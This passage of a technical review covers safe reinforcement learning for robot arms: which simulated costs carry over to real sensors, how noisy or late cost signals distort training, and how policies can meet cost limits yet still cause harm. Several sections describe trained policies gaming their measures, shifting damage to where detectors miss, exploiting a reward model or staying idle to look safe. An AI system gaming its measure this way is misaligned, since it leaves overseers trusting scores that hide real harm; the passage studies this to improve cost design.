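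*ForceHarness* also reports false forces caused by friction. The controller moved the arm by setting a target slightly ahead of the joints. When the joints stopped short of the target, the motors kept pushing against friction, and the estimate counted that push as an outside force. Relaxing the target reduced the typical difference between successive readings at rest from 1.07 to 0.08 newtons. Even so, the system compares the weights of lifted objects only within an episode and doesn't convert them to grams.

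### Motor current and touch

Cheaper arms have no torque sensors, but their motors draw more current when they push harder. The current gives the torque at the motor, but friction in the gearbox changes that torque before it reaches the link, so a light touch can go undetected.

Learned models can partly make up for this. In *NeuralActuator* (2026), a network estimated the force while an arm lifted and held weights of 200 to 600 grams, with an average error of 0.26 to 0.42 newtons. The paper's tests on a Franka arm used a later recorded state as an input, so they don't show how well the method would work in real time. *FACTR 2* (2026) includes a test that any laboratory can copy, in which the arm moves for five minutes without touching anything, so any nonzero reading is an error.

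Tactile pads measure pressure on the fingertips, so they are well suited to measuring contact with an egg or a strawberry. They measure the location and spread of a contact as well as its strength. They can measure a collision at the elbow or at the far end of a held box only through the change it causes in the grip. A tactile skin over the whole arm would cover the elbow but require much more hardware.

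### Which simulator signals have a real counterpart?

Fan and colleagues worked out what a physical robot would need to supply the nine signals that the eight constraints in SafeVLA-Bench depend on. They label a signal "direct" if a standard arm already supplies it, and "recalibrate" if common instruments can supply it after calibration and with a new threshold.

| Simulator signal | Measurement on a real robot | Grade |
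|---|---|---|
| Gripper touches an object | Grasp flag, or finger width and grip force | Direct |
| Highest joint torque | Joint sensors or motor current | Direct |
| Arm touches itself | Joint angles and a 3D model of the arm | Direct |
| Force between arm and furniture | Momentum observer and a model of the scene | Recalibrate |
| Force between held object and furniture | Wrist sensor with payload compensation | Recalibrate |
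| Highest force in any contact pair | The larger of the two estimates above | Recalibrate, partial coverage |
| Tilt of the held object | Wrist orientation, as long as the grasp holds | Recalibrate |
| Height of the held object | Hand height above the table, as long as the grasp holds | Recalibrate |
| Movement of bystander objects | Motion capture, markers or several cameras | Added sensor |

The grades measure the cost of installing each signal, and they hide some permanent losses.

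- **Forces merge.** A real arm gives one total force instead of a force per contact pair. If the cereal box presses on the shelf and leans on the wineglass at the same time, the wrist sensor gives their sum, and no threshold on that sum protects the glass without also restricting the shelf contact.
- **Contacts between two scene objects vanish.** If the box topples a bottle and the bottle hits the wineglass, nothing on the robot measures the second collision.
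- **Movement needs an outside view.** Joint angles give no information about an object that the robot isn't holding. Without cameras or markers, a designer has to leave out the displacement constraint.

Even tilt measurements can be wrong, because a cup can turn in the fingers and spill its water while the wrist stays level, so the program needs a separate check for slipping.

### The trial on an SO-101 arm

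Fan and colleagues also tested a low-cost arm, the SO-101, which has five joints and a gripper but no joint-torque or wrist sensing. Its servos give load readings, but these were uncalibrated, so there was no usable signal for the three force constraints or the torque limit. The team left out self-collision because they had not validated a collision model for the arm, and they left out tilt because the objects were sealed packages. Two of the three "direct" signals were therefore unavailable.

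One team member scored the two remaining constraints, bystander displacement and a stable grasp, from front-camera and wrist-camera videos. A bystander object counted as displaced only if it visibly moved or tipped, which is a coarser test than the simulator's 5-millimetre threshold. The policy, a small VLA called SmolVLA that was fine-tuned on 200 human demonstrations, made ten attempts to put each of four packages into a box.

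The robot succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts, and 4 of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box, and in one the robot also moved another object. The other four attempts in which it moved another object failed. With so few attempts, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent.

Slips or early drops caused every unsafe success on the real arm, but the slip constraint flagged none of the unsafe successes in LIBERO's simulated tasks. The comparison isn't direct because the arms, objects and rules differ, but it suggests that simulated grasps hold more firmly than real ones or that the simulator's slip rule is too lenient.

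### Simulated and measured forces side by side

Direct comparisons of the same movement in simulation and on hardware are rare and small. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026), a robot finger tapped a flat surface three times in MuJoCo, then repeated the sequence on a physical surface fitted with a force sensor. The forces differed by 5.3 newtons (root mean square) even though the commands, starting position, controller settings and effort limit were the same. That is about the force at which ManiPhysicsBench predicts the first crack in an egg. The paper names the contact model, the give in the hardware and the motors' response as possible causes. The test covers only one finger and one sequence, but because of this gap the team trained its force estimators for the physical robot on real measurements.

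*Tacinf* (2026) compares grip force task by task for its four most successful policies, which shows whether the simulated gripper squeezes harder than the real one. This is useful because a consistent error in one direction is easier to correct than a random one.

*Factory* (2022), a simulator for assembly tasks, provides a looser comparison. Its simulated fingertip forces during nut-turning fell in the middle of the range measured when people turned nuts with an instrumented wrench. That range is so wide that quite inaccurate simulated forces could also fall within it.

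Other real-arm tests, such as the cereal task of Balaji and colleagues and the tofu trial of Guo and colleagues, compared outcomes but not forces. According to Zhang's (2026) thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*, public datasets rarely pair high-rate force recordings with labelled failures, which is probably one reason larger comparisons don't exist.

### Force-limited policies on real arms

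*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has the most extensive hardware test. It trained policies in simulation to insert a peg, mesh a gear and thread a nut. Each policy received a force limit of between 5 and 10 newtons as an input, and lost reward for every newton above it. The penalty used the exact simulated force, but the policy received a reading with about 1 newton of added noise. The simulation imitated joint friction by setting commands to zero if they fell below a random level of up to 5 newtons. The policies then ran without further training on a Franka arm, which estimated the force from its joint torques.

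The table gives the success rate and the average peak force over 45 real attempts per entry. IndustReal is an earlier training method that uses neither a force reading nor a force penalty.

| Task | FORGE | FORGE without the force reading | IndustReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm peg | 84%, 12.8 N | 82%, 14.2 N | 82%, 21.2 N |
| Gear | 98%, 15.1 N | 93%, 14.7 N | 87%, 20.5 N |
| M16 nut | 69%, 14.5 N | 40%, 15.0 N | 36%, 22.3 N |

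FORGE's peak forces were about a third lower than IndustReal's but still exceeded 10 newtons, the highest limit used in training. The average force during contact was 5.5 to 8 newtons. A penalty on summed excess force allows short peaks above the limit, so a designer who needs a hard ceiling should set the limit well below that ceiling.

In the middle column, removing the force reading hardly changed the peaks. Much of the gentleness therefore came from training with the penalty and carried over without a sensor. The reading mattered more in a separate test with the peg, where Noseworthy and colleagues varied the stiffness of the arm's controller. With the reading, the average force stayed low at every stiffness, but without it the force often exceeded the 7.5-newton limit at the stiffer settings.

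One test used a buckle that needs 15 newtons to snap shut to check whether the robot stayed within its force limit. The limit started at 7.5 newtons and rose by 5 after each failed attempt. In nine of ten runs the buckle closed on the third attempt, at a limit of 17.5 newtons. In the other run it closed at a limit of 12.5, so the robot must have exceeded its limit.

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak et al., 2024) trained a Franka arm to push a peg through a maze by touch alone. The cost was 1 for a violation, meaning a force above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A violation ended the attempt. One network predicted the risk of a violation from the force readings and the next movement, and a second network chose a safer movement whenever the risk was too high. In simulation, the trained policy finished 100 of 100 attempts without a violation. On the real arm it finished 4 of 5 and got stuck at a turn in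 the fifth. The paper attributes this to differences in the physics and imprecise simulated force sensing. After retraining with noise in the simulated readings, the policy finished 6 of 6.

The improvement amounts to a single attempt, so it is weak evidence that the noise helped. In a maze of a different shape, the robot never found the exit but didn't exceed the force limit, so the safety behaviour may transfer more easily than the skill. A later version in Zhang's thesis checks the risk many times during each movement and can stop the movement partway. That version succeeded in ten real runs in a row.

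VLAs can also run under a force limit. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) inserted a connector in 27 of 30 real attempts without reaching the force thresholds for a warning or a stop. With two simpler safety layers, 18 and 11 of 30 attempts met the same criterion.

All these tasks involve slow, deliberate contact, mostly at forces under about 25 newtons. They are good evidence that limits on pressing force carry over to real arms, but they don't test the fast knocks that cause most force violations in simulation.

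### Which costs to keep

| Cost in simulation | What to do on a real arm |
|---|---|
| Joint torque, self-collision, arm speed | Keep, using the maker's limit for each joint |
| Steady pressing by the held object | Keep, with a wrist sensor and payload compensation |
| Steady pressing by the arm | Keep with a wider margin, and avoid nearly straight postures |
| Peak force of a knock | Replace with impulse, or with speed just before contact |
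| Squeezing a fragile object | Keep only with force sensing in the fingers |
| Separate limits for each contact pair | Replace with one limit, set for the most fragile object within reach |
| Movement of bystander objects | Replace with a comparison of camera images and a larger threshold |
| Collisions between two scene objects | Drop, and inspect the objects afterwards |

Any force limit should be clearly above the highest reading in a contact-free test like the one in *FACTR 2*, run with the robot at full working speed and carrying a typical load. Otherwise the cost will penalise fast movement as if it were contact.

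The right sensor depends on the scene. In LIBERO's spatial tasks, where most violations are displaced objects, a robot with excellent force sensing but no object tracking would appear almost perfectly safe. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, force sensing matters far more, because force constraints account for 48 to 70 per cent of the violations in successful episodes and displacement accounts for 2 to 6 per cent.

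Leaving out a constraint can only raise the share of episodes that count as safe. A team should therefore rescore the simulated episodes using only the signals available on the real arm before comparing the two.

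## What do noisy, late or missing costs do to learning?

On a real robot, a cost limit applies to detected harm. This can differ a lot from actual harm because detectors miss some breakages, raise false alarms and sometimes respond late. These errors do limited damage to learning if their rates are constant, but much more if the rates change with the robot's behaviour.

### What a limit on measured harm allows

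Suppose an episode costs 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. A share h of episodes causes harm. The detector catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The measured rate m, and the true harm that a limit d on it allows, are

$$m=s\,h+f\,(1-h)\le d\quad\Rightarrow\quad h\le\frac{d-f}{s-f}\qquad(s>f)$$

The table gives the allowed true harm for a limit of 5 per cent.

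| False alarms, f | Detector catches 95% | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Missed events loosen the limit and false alarms tighten it. When the false-alarm rate f reaches 5 per cent, only a completely harmless policy meets the limit, and above that no policy does. A Lagrange multiplier would then keep rising, and training would push the robot away from whatever sets off false alarms, which could be any fast movement near glassware.

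Adding up alarms over control steps makes this worse. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one step in 1,000 gives a harmless 200-step episode an average cost of 0.2, four times a limit of 0.05.

If s and f stay constant, a designer can correct for them by changing the limit. The measured rate is f + (s − f)h, which is the true rate multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and measured harm therefore also has the best trade-off between reward and true harm. Only the multiplier on harm differs, and training adjusts that anyway. To hold true harm to 5 per cent when s is 80 per cent and f is 3 per cent, the designer should set the measured limit at 0.8 × 5 + 0.03 × 95 = 6.85 per cent.

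### Training favours what the detector misses

In practice, s and f change as the policy learns. A policy can lower its measured cost by causing less harm or by causing harm that the detector misses, and the optimiser treats the two alike. For example, if a camera catches 95 per cent of the glasses toppled in front of the arm but only 20 per cent of those toppled behind it, the policy can lower its measured cost by toppling glasses behind the arm instead of in front.

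| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a glass toppled in front | 8% | 2% |
| Episodes with a glass toppled behind | 2% | 12% |
| True harm | 10% | 14% |
| Measured harm | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Share of harm the detector catches | 80% | 31% |

The policy now meets a 5 per cent limit but breaks more glasses than before. With s fixed at 80 per cent, the formula would have given an upper bound of 6.25 per cent.

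Such solutions may also be easier to find than the intended ones. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner can raise its score by covering dirt instead of removing it. Covering takes a single action, which random exploration finds easily, while delivering dirt to the bin takes a chain of correct actions. The paper adds a separate cost for covering dirt and for ending the episode with undelivered dirt in hand, but this remedy works only for tricks the designer already knows about.

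Learned cost predictions have the same weakness even without a detector. Training shifts the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, including those whose cost the prediction underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this with an extra, memory-based cost. In its simulated running tasks, which have a speed limit, the policy stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

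Rare disasters make it more likely that a model will underestimate the average cost. If 95 episodes cost 1 each and five cost 100, the average is about 6, but a model that assumes costs spread symmetrically around the typical episode might put it near 1. The policy would then appear to meet a limit of 5 that it actually exceeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which learns costs from people's preferences, describes this failure and changes the cost model to allow for a long tail of high-cost episodes.

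A cost model can also miss a danger entirely. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of simulated agents inside a learned model of their environment and set the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. If such a model misses a rare unsafe event that keeps the real cost above the limit, the multiplier grows without end, but the penalty is the multiplier times a predicted cost of zero, so the policy never changes. The growing multiplier at least makes the problem visible. If the multiplier were set from the predicted cost, it would fall to zero and the log would show no sign of the problem.

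### Setting the limit from a test of the detector

A designer can only estimate s and f from a test. Suppose the detector caught 32 of 40 staged breakages and wrongly flagged 9 of 300 clean episodes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 65 to 90 per cent for s and from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent for f. To hold true harm to 5 per cent even in the worst case, the designer has to use the lower end of both intervals, which sets the limit on measured harm at about 4.8 per cent instead of 6.85. But if f is really 5.6 per cent, even a harmless policy would break that limit. Clean episodes are easy to collect, so the designer can run more of them to narrow the interval for f. With 3,000 clean episodes and the same share of false alarms, it narrows to about 2.4 to 3.7 per cent, and a limit of 5.5 per cent is safe and attainable.

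Some designers accept more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe situations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a cost function that flags danger early. One draft for a box-pushing task flagged 40 per cent of safe samples. The model was then prompted that this was too conservative and given a target of 10 to 30 per cent. Its next draft flagged anything within 45 centimetres of a hazard or 60 centimetres of a pillar. The paper notes that such functions can still miss some unsafe samples.

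A false-alarm rate that high uses up most of the limit. If a detector with a false-alarm rate f of 20 per cent and a sensitivity s of 95 per cent scored whole episodes, a harmless policy would have a measured harm rate of 20 per cent, and a policy that did harm in 5 per cent of episodes would have one of 23.75 per cent. A four-point shift in f would hide the difference. Warnings that trigger easily seem better suited to steering the robot away from danger during an episode than to checking whether a policy meets a limit.

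All of these corrections become wrong if s changes during training, so someone has to keep measuring s. The most direct way is to inspect a random sample of the episodes that raised no alarm. In the example with the two kinds of toppled glass, this check would find a broken glass in about 2 of 100 such episodes before training and in about 10 of 100 afterwards.

### Late costs land on the wrong action

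HD-Guard, the vision-language monitor that Pu and colleagues tested, takes about 3.1 seconds to respond. At 20 control steps a second, its alarm arrives about 62 steps after a glass tips, when the arm may already be reaching for the next object. If the program assigns the cost to the step when the alarm arrives, it penalises the reaching. When the delay is known, the program can avoid this by storing the time of the camera image with each verdict and assigning the cost to the steps around that time.

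This doesn't help when the harm itself comes late, as when a mug left on a table's edge falls much later. A cost critic, a network that learns to predict future cost from the current state, can help here. Once it has learned that mugs near an edge tend to fall, its prediction rises when the robot puts the mug down there, and that increase counts against the placement. The critic can learn this only if its input shows where the mug is.

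Sometimes the only signal is a verdict on the whole episode, for instance because a person inspects the kitchen afterwards. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) turns such verdicts into labels for single states, accepts that many of these labels are wrong, and trains a classifier on them. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, instead learn how much each step lowered the chance that the episode was still acceptable:

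$$P(\text{still acceptable})=\prod_t p_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\log p_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log 0.9\approx0.105$$

A network outputs a factor p between 0 and 1 for each step, and training adjusts it until the product of an episode's factors matches the verdict on that episode. Each step costs −ln p. A step that leaves the chance of an acceptable episode unchanged has a factor of 1 and costs nothing. If brushing against a glass halves the chance, that step costs 0.69. The limit on average cost is meant to require that at least 90 per cent of episodes be acceptable, but it is much stricter. If nine episodes in ten had a probability of 1 and the tenth had 0.01, the average probability would be just over 90 per cent, but the average cost would be 0.46, more than four times the limit.

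Low and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that circle a point or run, with a hidden cost limit of 25. The average cost stayed under the limit in all eight tasks of their main comparison, while a simpler method given the same feedback exceeded it in five. Compared with a learner given the true cost, their method lost no reward in some tasks and up to about a fifth in one.

The method has two limitations for a kitchen robot. It needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task, and each label would require an inspection. The learned costs also peaked near the moment when the hidden total crossed the limit. This is good evidence that the method locates the violation, but for the mug on the edge, it could assign the cost to the fall instead of the placement. Extra checks during the episode narrow the search. If the scene was intact at step 20 but not at step 40, the damage happened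 between those steps.

### The multiplier reacts to past episodes

The Lagrange multiplier changes only after a batch of episodes has ended. With SafeDojo's settings, an average cost of 0.6 against a limit of 0.2 raises the multiplier by 0.02 per batch. If it starts at 0 and the policy doesn't change its behaviour until it reaches 1, 50 batches exceed the limit first. If the multiplier overshoots to 1.2 and the average cost drops to 0.1, it falls by only 0.005 per batch. It then takes 40 batches to return to 1, during which the robot is more cautious than it needs to be.

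*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this trade-off between reacting too slowly and too hard, and compares the usual multiplier update to the integral part of a controller, which responds only to accumulated error. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising. In the eight tasks of Low and colleagues, learners with the true cost finished above the limit in three tasks with the usual multiplier and in one with the PID version. All of these excesses were under five points, so the PID version's advantage is modest.

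Even the step that uses the multiplier is late. In the algorithm that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, the policy update uses the multiplier computed from the previous batch. For a small update of size η, the cost changes by roughly

$$\Delta J_C\approx\eta\,\lVert v\rVert^2(\lambda_0-\lambda),\qquad \lambda_0=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where u and v are the directions in which reward and cost rise fastest. The cost falls only if the multiplier λ exceeds λ₀, which is large when the actions that earn reward are also the ones that do harm. If the old multiplier can differ from the up-to-date one by as much as ε, the up-to-date one has to exceed λ₀ by at least ε before the designer can count on a falling cost.

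Making the multiplier move faster can reduce reward. In a continuous-control task, Shmueli and Shperberg found that their multiplier rose too slowly to meet a tight limit. Making its step size ten times as large met the limit but earned less reward. In simulated StarCraft battles, where each lost unit was a cost, agents avoided combat and won no battles when the multiplier was fixed at five times the level that weighs cost and reward equally.

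*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, argues that limits on cumulative cost already account for delayed feedback. That holds only if the cost arrives before the program totals the episode, because any later cost is missing from that update. If 60 per cent of damage is discovered within a day and the program updates daily, a 5 per cent limit allows a true damage rate of 5/0.6, or about 8.3 per cent.

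*Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) handles random delays by using only the feedback that arrives within a fixed window and tracking the probability that it does. It proves that the total constraint violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a problem with one decision per round, without the long sequences of movements that make it hard to match a robot's delayed costs to the movements that caused them.

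### Harm that the policy can't see

A simulator assigns a cost when the robot's elbow knocks over a vase, even if no camera showed the vase. The same image can therefore lead to a cost of 1 in some cases and 0 in others. Suppose something fragile stands behind the arm in one kitchen in ten, and pulling the elbow back always hits it. Pulling back then has an average cost of 0.1. Under a limit of 0.05, the policy can pull back only half the time, even in the nine in ten kitchens where doing so is harmless. Looking around first or remembering what the camera showed a few seconds ago would solve the problem, but a policy that acts only on the current image can do neither.

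Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, work out how much memory is enough. Their policy acts on the last l actions and the observations around them. Treating that window as if it were the full state changes the predicted cost by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2\,(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor and κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering. If the designer lowers the cost limit by δ(l), any policy that meets the lower limit in the simplified problem also meets the original one in the real problem.

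With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.5, the bound guarantees an error below 1 only if the window covers at least 15 actions. Zaccaria and colleagues tested the approach on a 7 × 7 grid with five possible observations and four actions, and even there a window of 15 would have more than 10²⁰ possible contents. Their experiments used much shorter histories and showed smaller violations as the window grew. The guarantee covers the average over all the policies seen during training, so the final policy could be worse. For a robot with cameras, the result offers only qualitative support for giving the policy and the cost critic a history, and for tightening the limit if that history is short.

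*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compresses a window of recent observations and actions into one summary. The summary feeds both the value estimate and a predictor of how risky each possible action is, and the controller becomes more cautious as the predicted risk rises. In simulation, the critic can also be given a vase's true position during training, because only the policy has to run on the real robot. This helps the critic identify more accurately which actions caused damage, but the policy still doesn't receive the vase's position.

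### Do image scores warn of a crash?

An early warning would remove much of the delay. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, reported one in June 2026 for simulated driving. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average danger score enters the multiplier update:

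$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_1\,(J_C-d)+\eta_2\,(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)$$

Here J_C is the average cost per episode, d the limit of 25, c̄ the average danger score and τ a reference level. A second score, for desirable scenes, adds a bonus to the reward. In one recorded race, the danger score rose several steps before contact. On the medium setting of the driving simulator MetaDrive, the share of catastrophes (episodes with more than four times the allowed cost) fell from 41 to 26 per cent. There was no improvement on the easy and hard settings.

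In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) withdrew their main explanation. They ran larger tests, reported in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, and found a different pattern.

| Setting | Catastrophes, standard method | Catastrophes, with image scores |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, car reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

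They also tested directly whether the scores gave early warning in the racing task, over 360 episodes and from 1 to 40 steps before contact. All 96 AUC values lay between 15 and 50 per cent, and a useful warning would have an AUC above 50. On average the scores were lower before a crash than at other times.

Even a good warning score would have been of little use with this update rule. The rule averages the score over a whole round of training, which discards the order of events, so the multiplier can't respond to a particular approach to a barrier. The added term also never exceeded 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and limit was about 15. Removing the term from the recorded updates changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004 in any run.

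The drop on the hard setting probably comes from the reward bonus. Part of it may reflect cars driving less rather than driving more safely. With image scores, 29 per cent of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5 per cent for the standard method. Two separately trained sets of the same method also differed by about 8 points on this setting, which is large compared with the 12-point gain.

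The September results deserve more weight because they rest on more episodes and measure anticipation instead of inferring it from one race. Collisions may still be predictable from images, since SafeDojo's contact predictor, trained on labelled collisions, did far better than guessing on simulated arms. The September results suggest checking whether an early-warning score rises before harm on episodes left out of training, and whether the learning rule keeps the score attached to the step it came from. Keeping it attached isn't sufficient by itself. In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported that adding the danger score to the cost at each step raised the catastrophe rate from 13 to 20 per cent with one learning algorithm.

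### Margins that grow as a verdict ages

A detector's output also goes out of date while the robot acts on it. If a camera system checks for people once a second, a hand can enter the workspace just after an image is taken, and the robot will keep treating the space as safe until the next report. Always assuming a person is present would avoid this, but the robot might then never get past a cardboard box left in its way.

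A compromise is to let the keep-out distance depend on the age of the verdict. The program holds a probability p that the object ahead is a person. A new verdict moves it up or down, and between verdicts it drifts back to a cautious default:

$$p(a)=p_{\text{default}}+(p_0-p_{\text{default}})\,e^{-a/T},\qquad \text{margin}=r+p(a)\,R$$

Here a is the verdict's age, p₀ the probability just after it, T the time over which trust in it fades, r the margin for an ordinary object and R the extra margin for a person. With a default probability of 0.6, T = 1 second, r = 2 centimetres and R = 10 centimetres, a verdict of "object" that lowers p to 0.1 gives a margin of 3 centimetres. The margin grows to 5 centimetres after half a second and 7.3 after two seconds, so a robot that loses its detector slows down or stops instead of relying on its last verdict.

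The program has to measure a verdict's age from the moment the camera took the image. If it measures from the verdict's arrival, it underestimates the age by the detector's delay, so the margin is too small after a verdict of "object", and a slower detector makes the error larger. The default also has to be cautious enough. With a default of 0.6, the margin never reaches the full 12 centimetres on old evidence alone, so a designer who wants full protection after a detector failure needs a separate rule that stops the arm once the verdict passes a certain age.

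A distance cost in training can also use the aged margin. It then penalizes the policy more for passing close to an object on old information than for doing so just after a fresh look. This gives the policy a reason to wait for the next verdict or to turn its camera towards the object first.

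## How can a policy meet its cost limit and still do harm?

A robot can stay under the cost limit and still break things, even when the cost signal has no noise or delay. The limit applies only to the average total of the logged costs, and harm can be missed at any step between the physical event and that average.

| Step that fails | Harm that the limit doesn't catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | A kind of harm that nobody measures | The robot puts a hot pan on a plastic chopping board, or scratches the hob with a pot |
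| Measured signal | Harm through a contact pair with no cost | The gripper gently pushes a jar, and the jar tips a vase off the shelf |
| Measured signal | A peak between two logged steps | A cup chips against the tap in 2 milliseconds, but the program reads the force every 50 |
| Rule | A force just under the ceiling, held for a long time | The arm leans on a cupboard door with 195 newtons until a hinge bends |
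| Sum over time | Harm after the episode ends | The robot leaves a plate half over the edge of the counter |
| Limit | Rare, severe harm hidden in a low average | One episode in fifty destroys a glass |
| Limit | Safety by doing nothing | The robot never touches the dishes |

### How much the gaps can hide

Some gaps in what a cost measures are hard to close later. Fan and colleagues point out that a rule on heat or spilled contents needs signals their recordings lack, so someone would have to add the instruments and rerun the affected episodes.

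A cost can also cover too little of the robot. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated arm has to reach past pillars. The collision penalty depends only on the position of the end of the arm, and the pillars aren't solid, so the forearm can pass through one without a collision penalty. The penalty for the end of the arm is also low. Each step inside a pillar adds 0.2 and each step of the episode adds 0.05, so a detour is penalized more than going straight through if it takes more than four extra steps for each step it avoids inside a pillar.

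A second damage measure may miss a force held just under the force limit. In DamageSim, the damage model of Balaji and colleagues, a wineglass under a steady 14 newtons never takes any damage. That may be right for glass, but a ripe tomato can slowly give way under a load it would survive for a second.

A policy can meet its cost limit during an episode and still cause harm afterwards. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 97 simulated tasks built around particular hazards. In 30 of them, the danger lies in what the robot leaves behind, such as a bottle too near the edge of a shelf. Once a task counts as complete, the program holds the robot still and runs the scene for five more seconds. Four policies completed 35 per cent of their attempts at these 30 tasks on average, and 84 per cent of the completed attempts ended in an unsafe state. The scenes make this mistake likely,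 so the rate would be lower in an ordinary kitchen. But the five-second check would miss a plate that someone knocks off the counter an hour later. A cost based on the plate's distance from the edge would count this danger before the plate falls.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still cause severe damage in some episodes. Suppose the limit is 2 health points per episode on DamageSim's 100-point scale. A policy that destroys a glass in one of every 50 episodes and causes no other damage meets that limit. At ten episodes a day, it destroys 73 glasses a year. A separate limit on the share of episodes with severe harm would help, but a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without such harm to show with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than one episode in 1,000.

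Safety scores are most misleading when a policy fails to act. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs, without extra training, on 200 simulated household tasks. The VLAs kept every safety rule in 78 to 83 per cent of episodes but completed fewer than 2 per cent. In half to four fifths of the safe episodes, the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

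After training on safe demonstrations, the policies acted far more often. One of them, SmolVLA, committed violations in 37 per cent of episodes, up from 17 per cent, although the share fell among episodes in which it touched something. A limit of 20 per cent across all episodes would accept the useless earlier version and reject the better, retrained one.

Training can also teach a policy to do nothing. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, a policy rewarded for keeping an object on a reference path may learn not to touch it, because contact moves the object off the path.

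### When training finds the gap

A cost has a coverage gap if it misses some kinds of harm, whether or not anyone trains a policy against it. Exploitation happens when training makes the unmeasured harm more frequent because that harm leads to a better score under the flawed measure. The two can look identical in a single episode, so distinguishing them requires measuring the harm independently before and after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalises this idea by defining a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward.

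The best-documented case with a robot arm is in *CriticHack* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. The rewards came from Robometer, a model that scores attempts from camera images and the instruction. Success rose by 10 percentage points from 17 per cent, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 11 points from 14 per cent. When the reward came instead from the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by fewer than 2.

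The policies trained in simulation then ran on a physical Franka arm without further training, and the fault carried over. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24 per cent of 120 attempts, compared with 8 per cent before training and 10 per cent for policies trained on the simulator's record. Opening the wrong drawer does no damage, but a cost that omits a kind of damage would create the same incentive.

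The other cases are in simulation only. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) deliberately added flaws to the rewards. One was a region where a reaching arm could collect reward without doing its task, and a standard learning algorithm consistently found it. The other imitated a faulty sensor on a running robot by adding a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the robot ran fast and hit the ground hard. The robot trained with this bonus had lower true performance than one trained without it. These tests show that learners find such flaws even when random movement rarely would, but they don't measure how common the flaws are in real costs.

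Balaji and colleagues' policy dropped a plate to reach the counter sooner, exploiting a flaw that no one had planted. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) notes that learning agents also exploit simulator bugs during training, and that the PhysX engine pushes overlapping bodies apart fast.

Some rewards do not penalize excessive force. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests a grasping reward that rises with contact strength up to a maximum and then stays constant, so crushing an object scores as well as holding it firmly.

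### Why unmeasured harm grows along with success

Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the drawer result with a formula for training that also keeps the policy close to its starting point. If every episode with the same outcome c gets the same score s, the share of that outcome after training is

$$p_{\text{new}}(c)\ \propto\ p_0(c)\,e^{s_c/\beta}$$

where p₀ is the share before training and a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more frequent if its score is above the average. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, because most failures achieved nothing and scored low.

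A cost limit works the same way, because the Lagrangian subtracts the cost, weighted by a multiplier, from the reward. Suppose success earns 1, the penalty for detected harm is 1, and β is 0.5. The cost detects half of the harm.

| Outcome | Before training | Trained on reward only | Trained on reward and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no harm | 20% | 42% | 51% |
| Success, harm that the cost detects | 10% | 21% | 3% |
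| Success, harm that the cost misses | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Failure, no harm | 60% | 17% | 21% |
| All harm | 20% | 42% | 29% |

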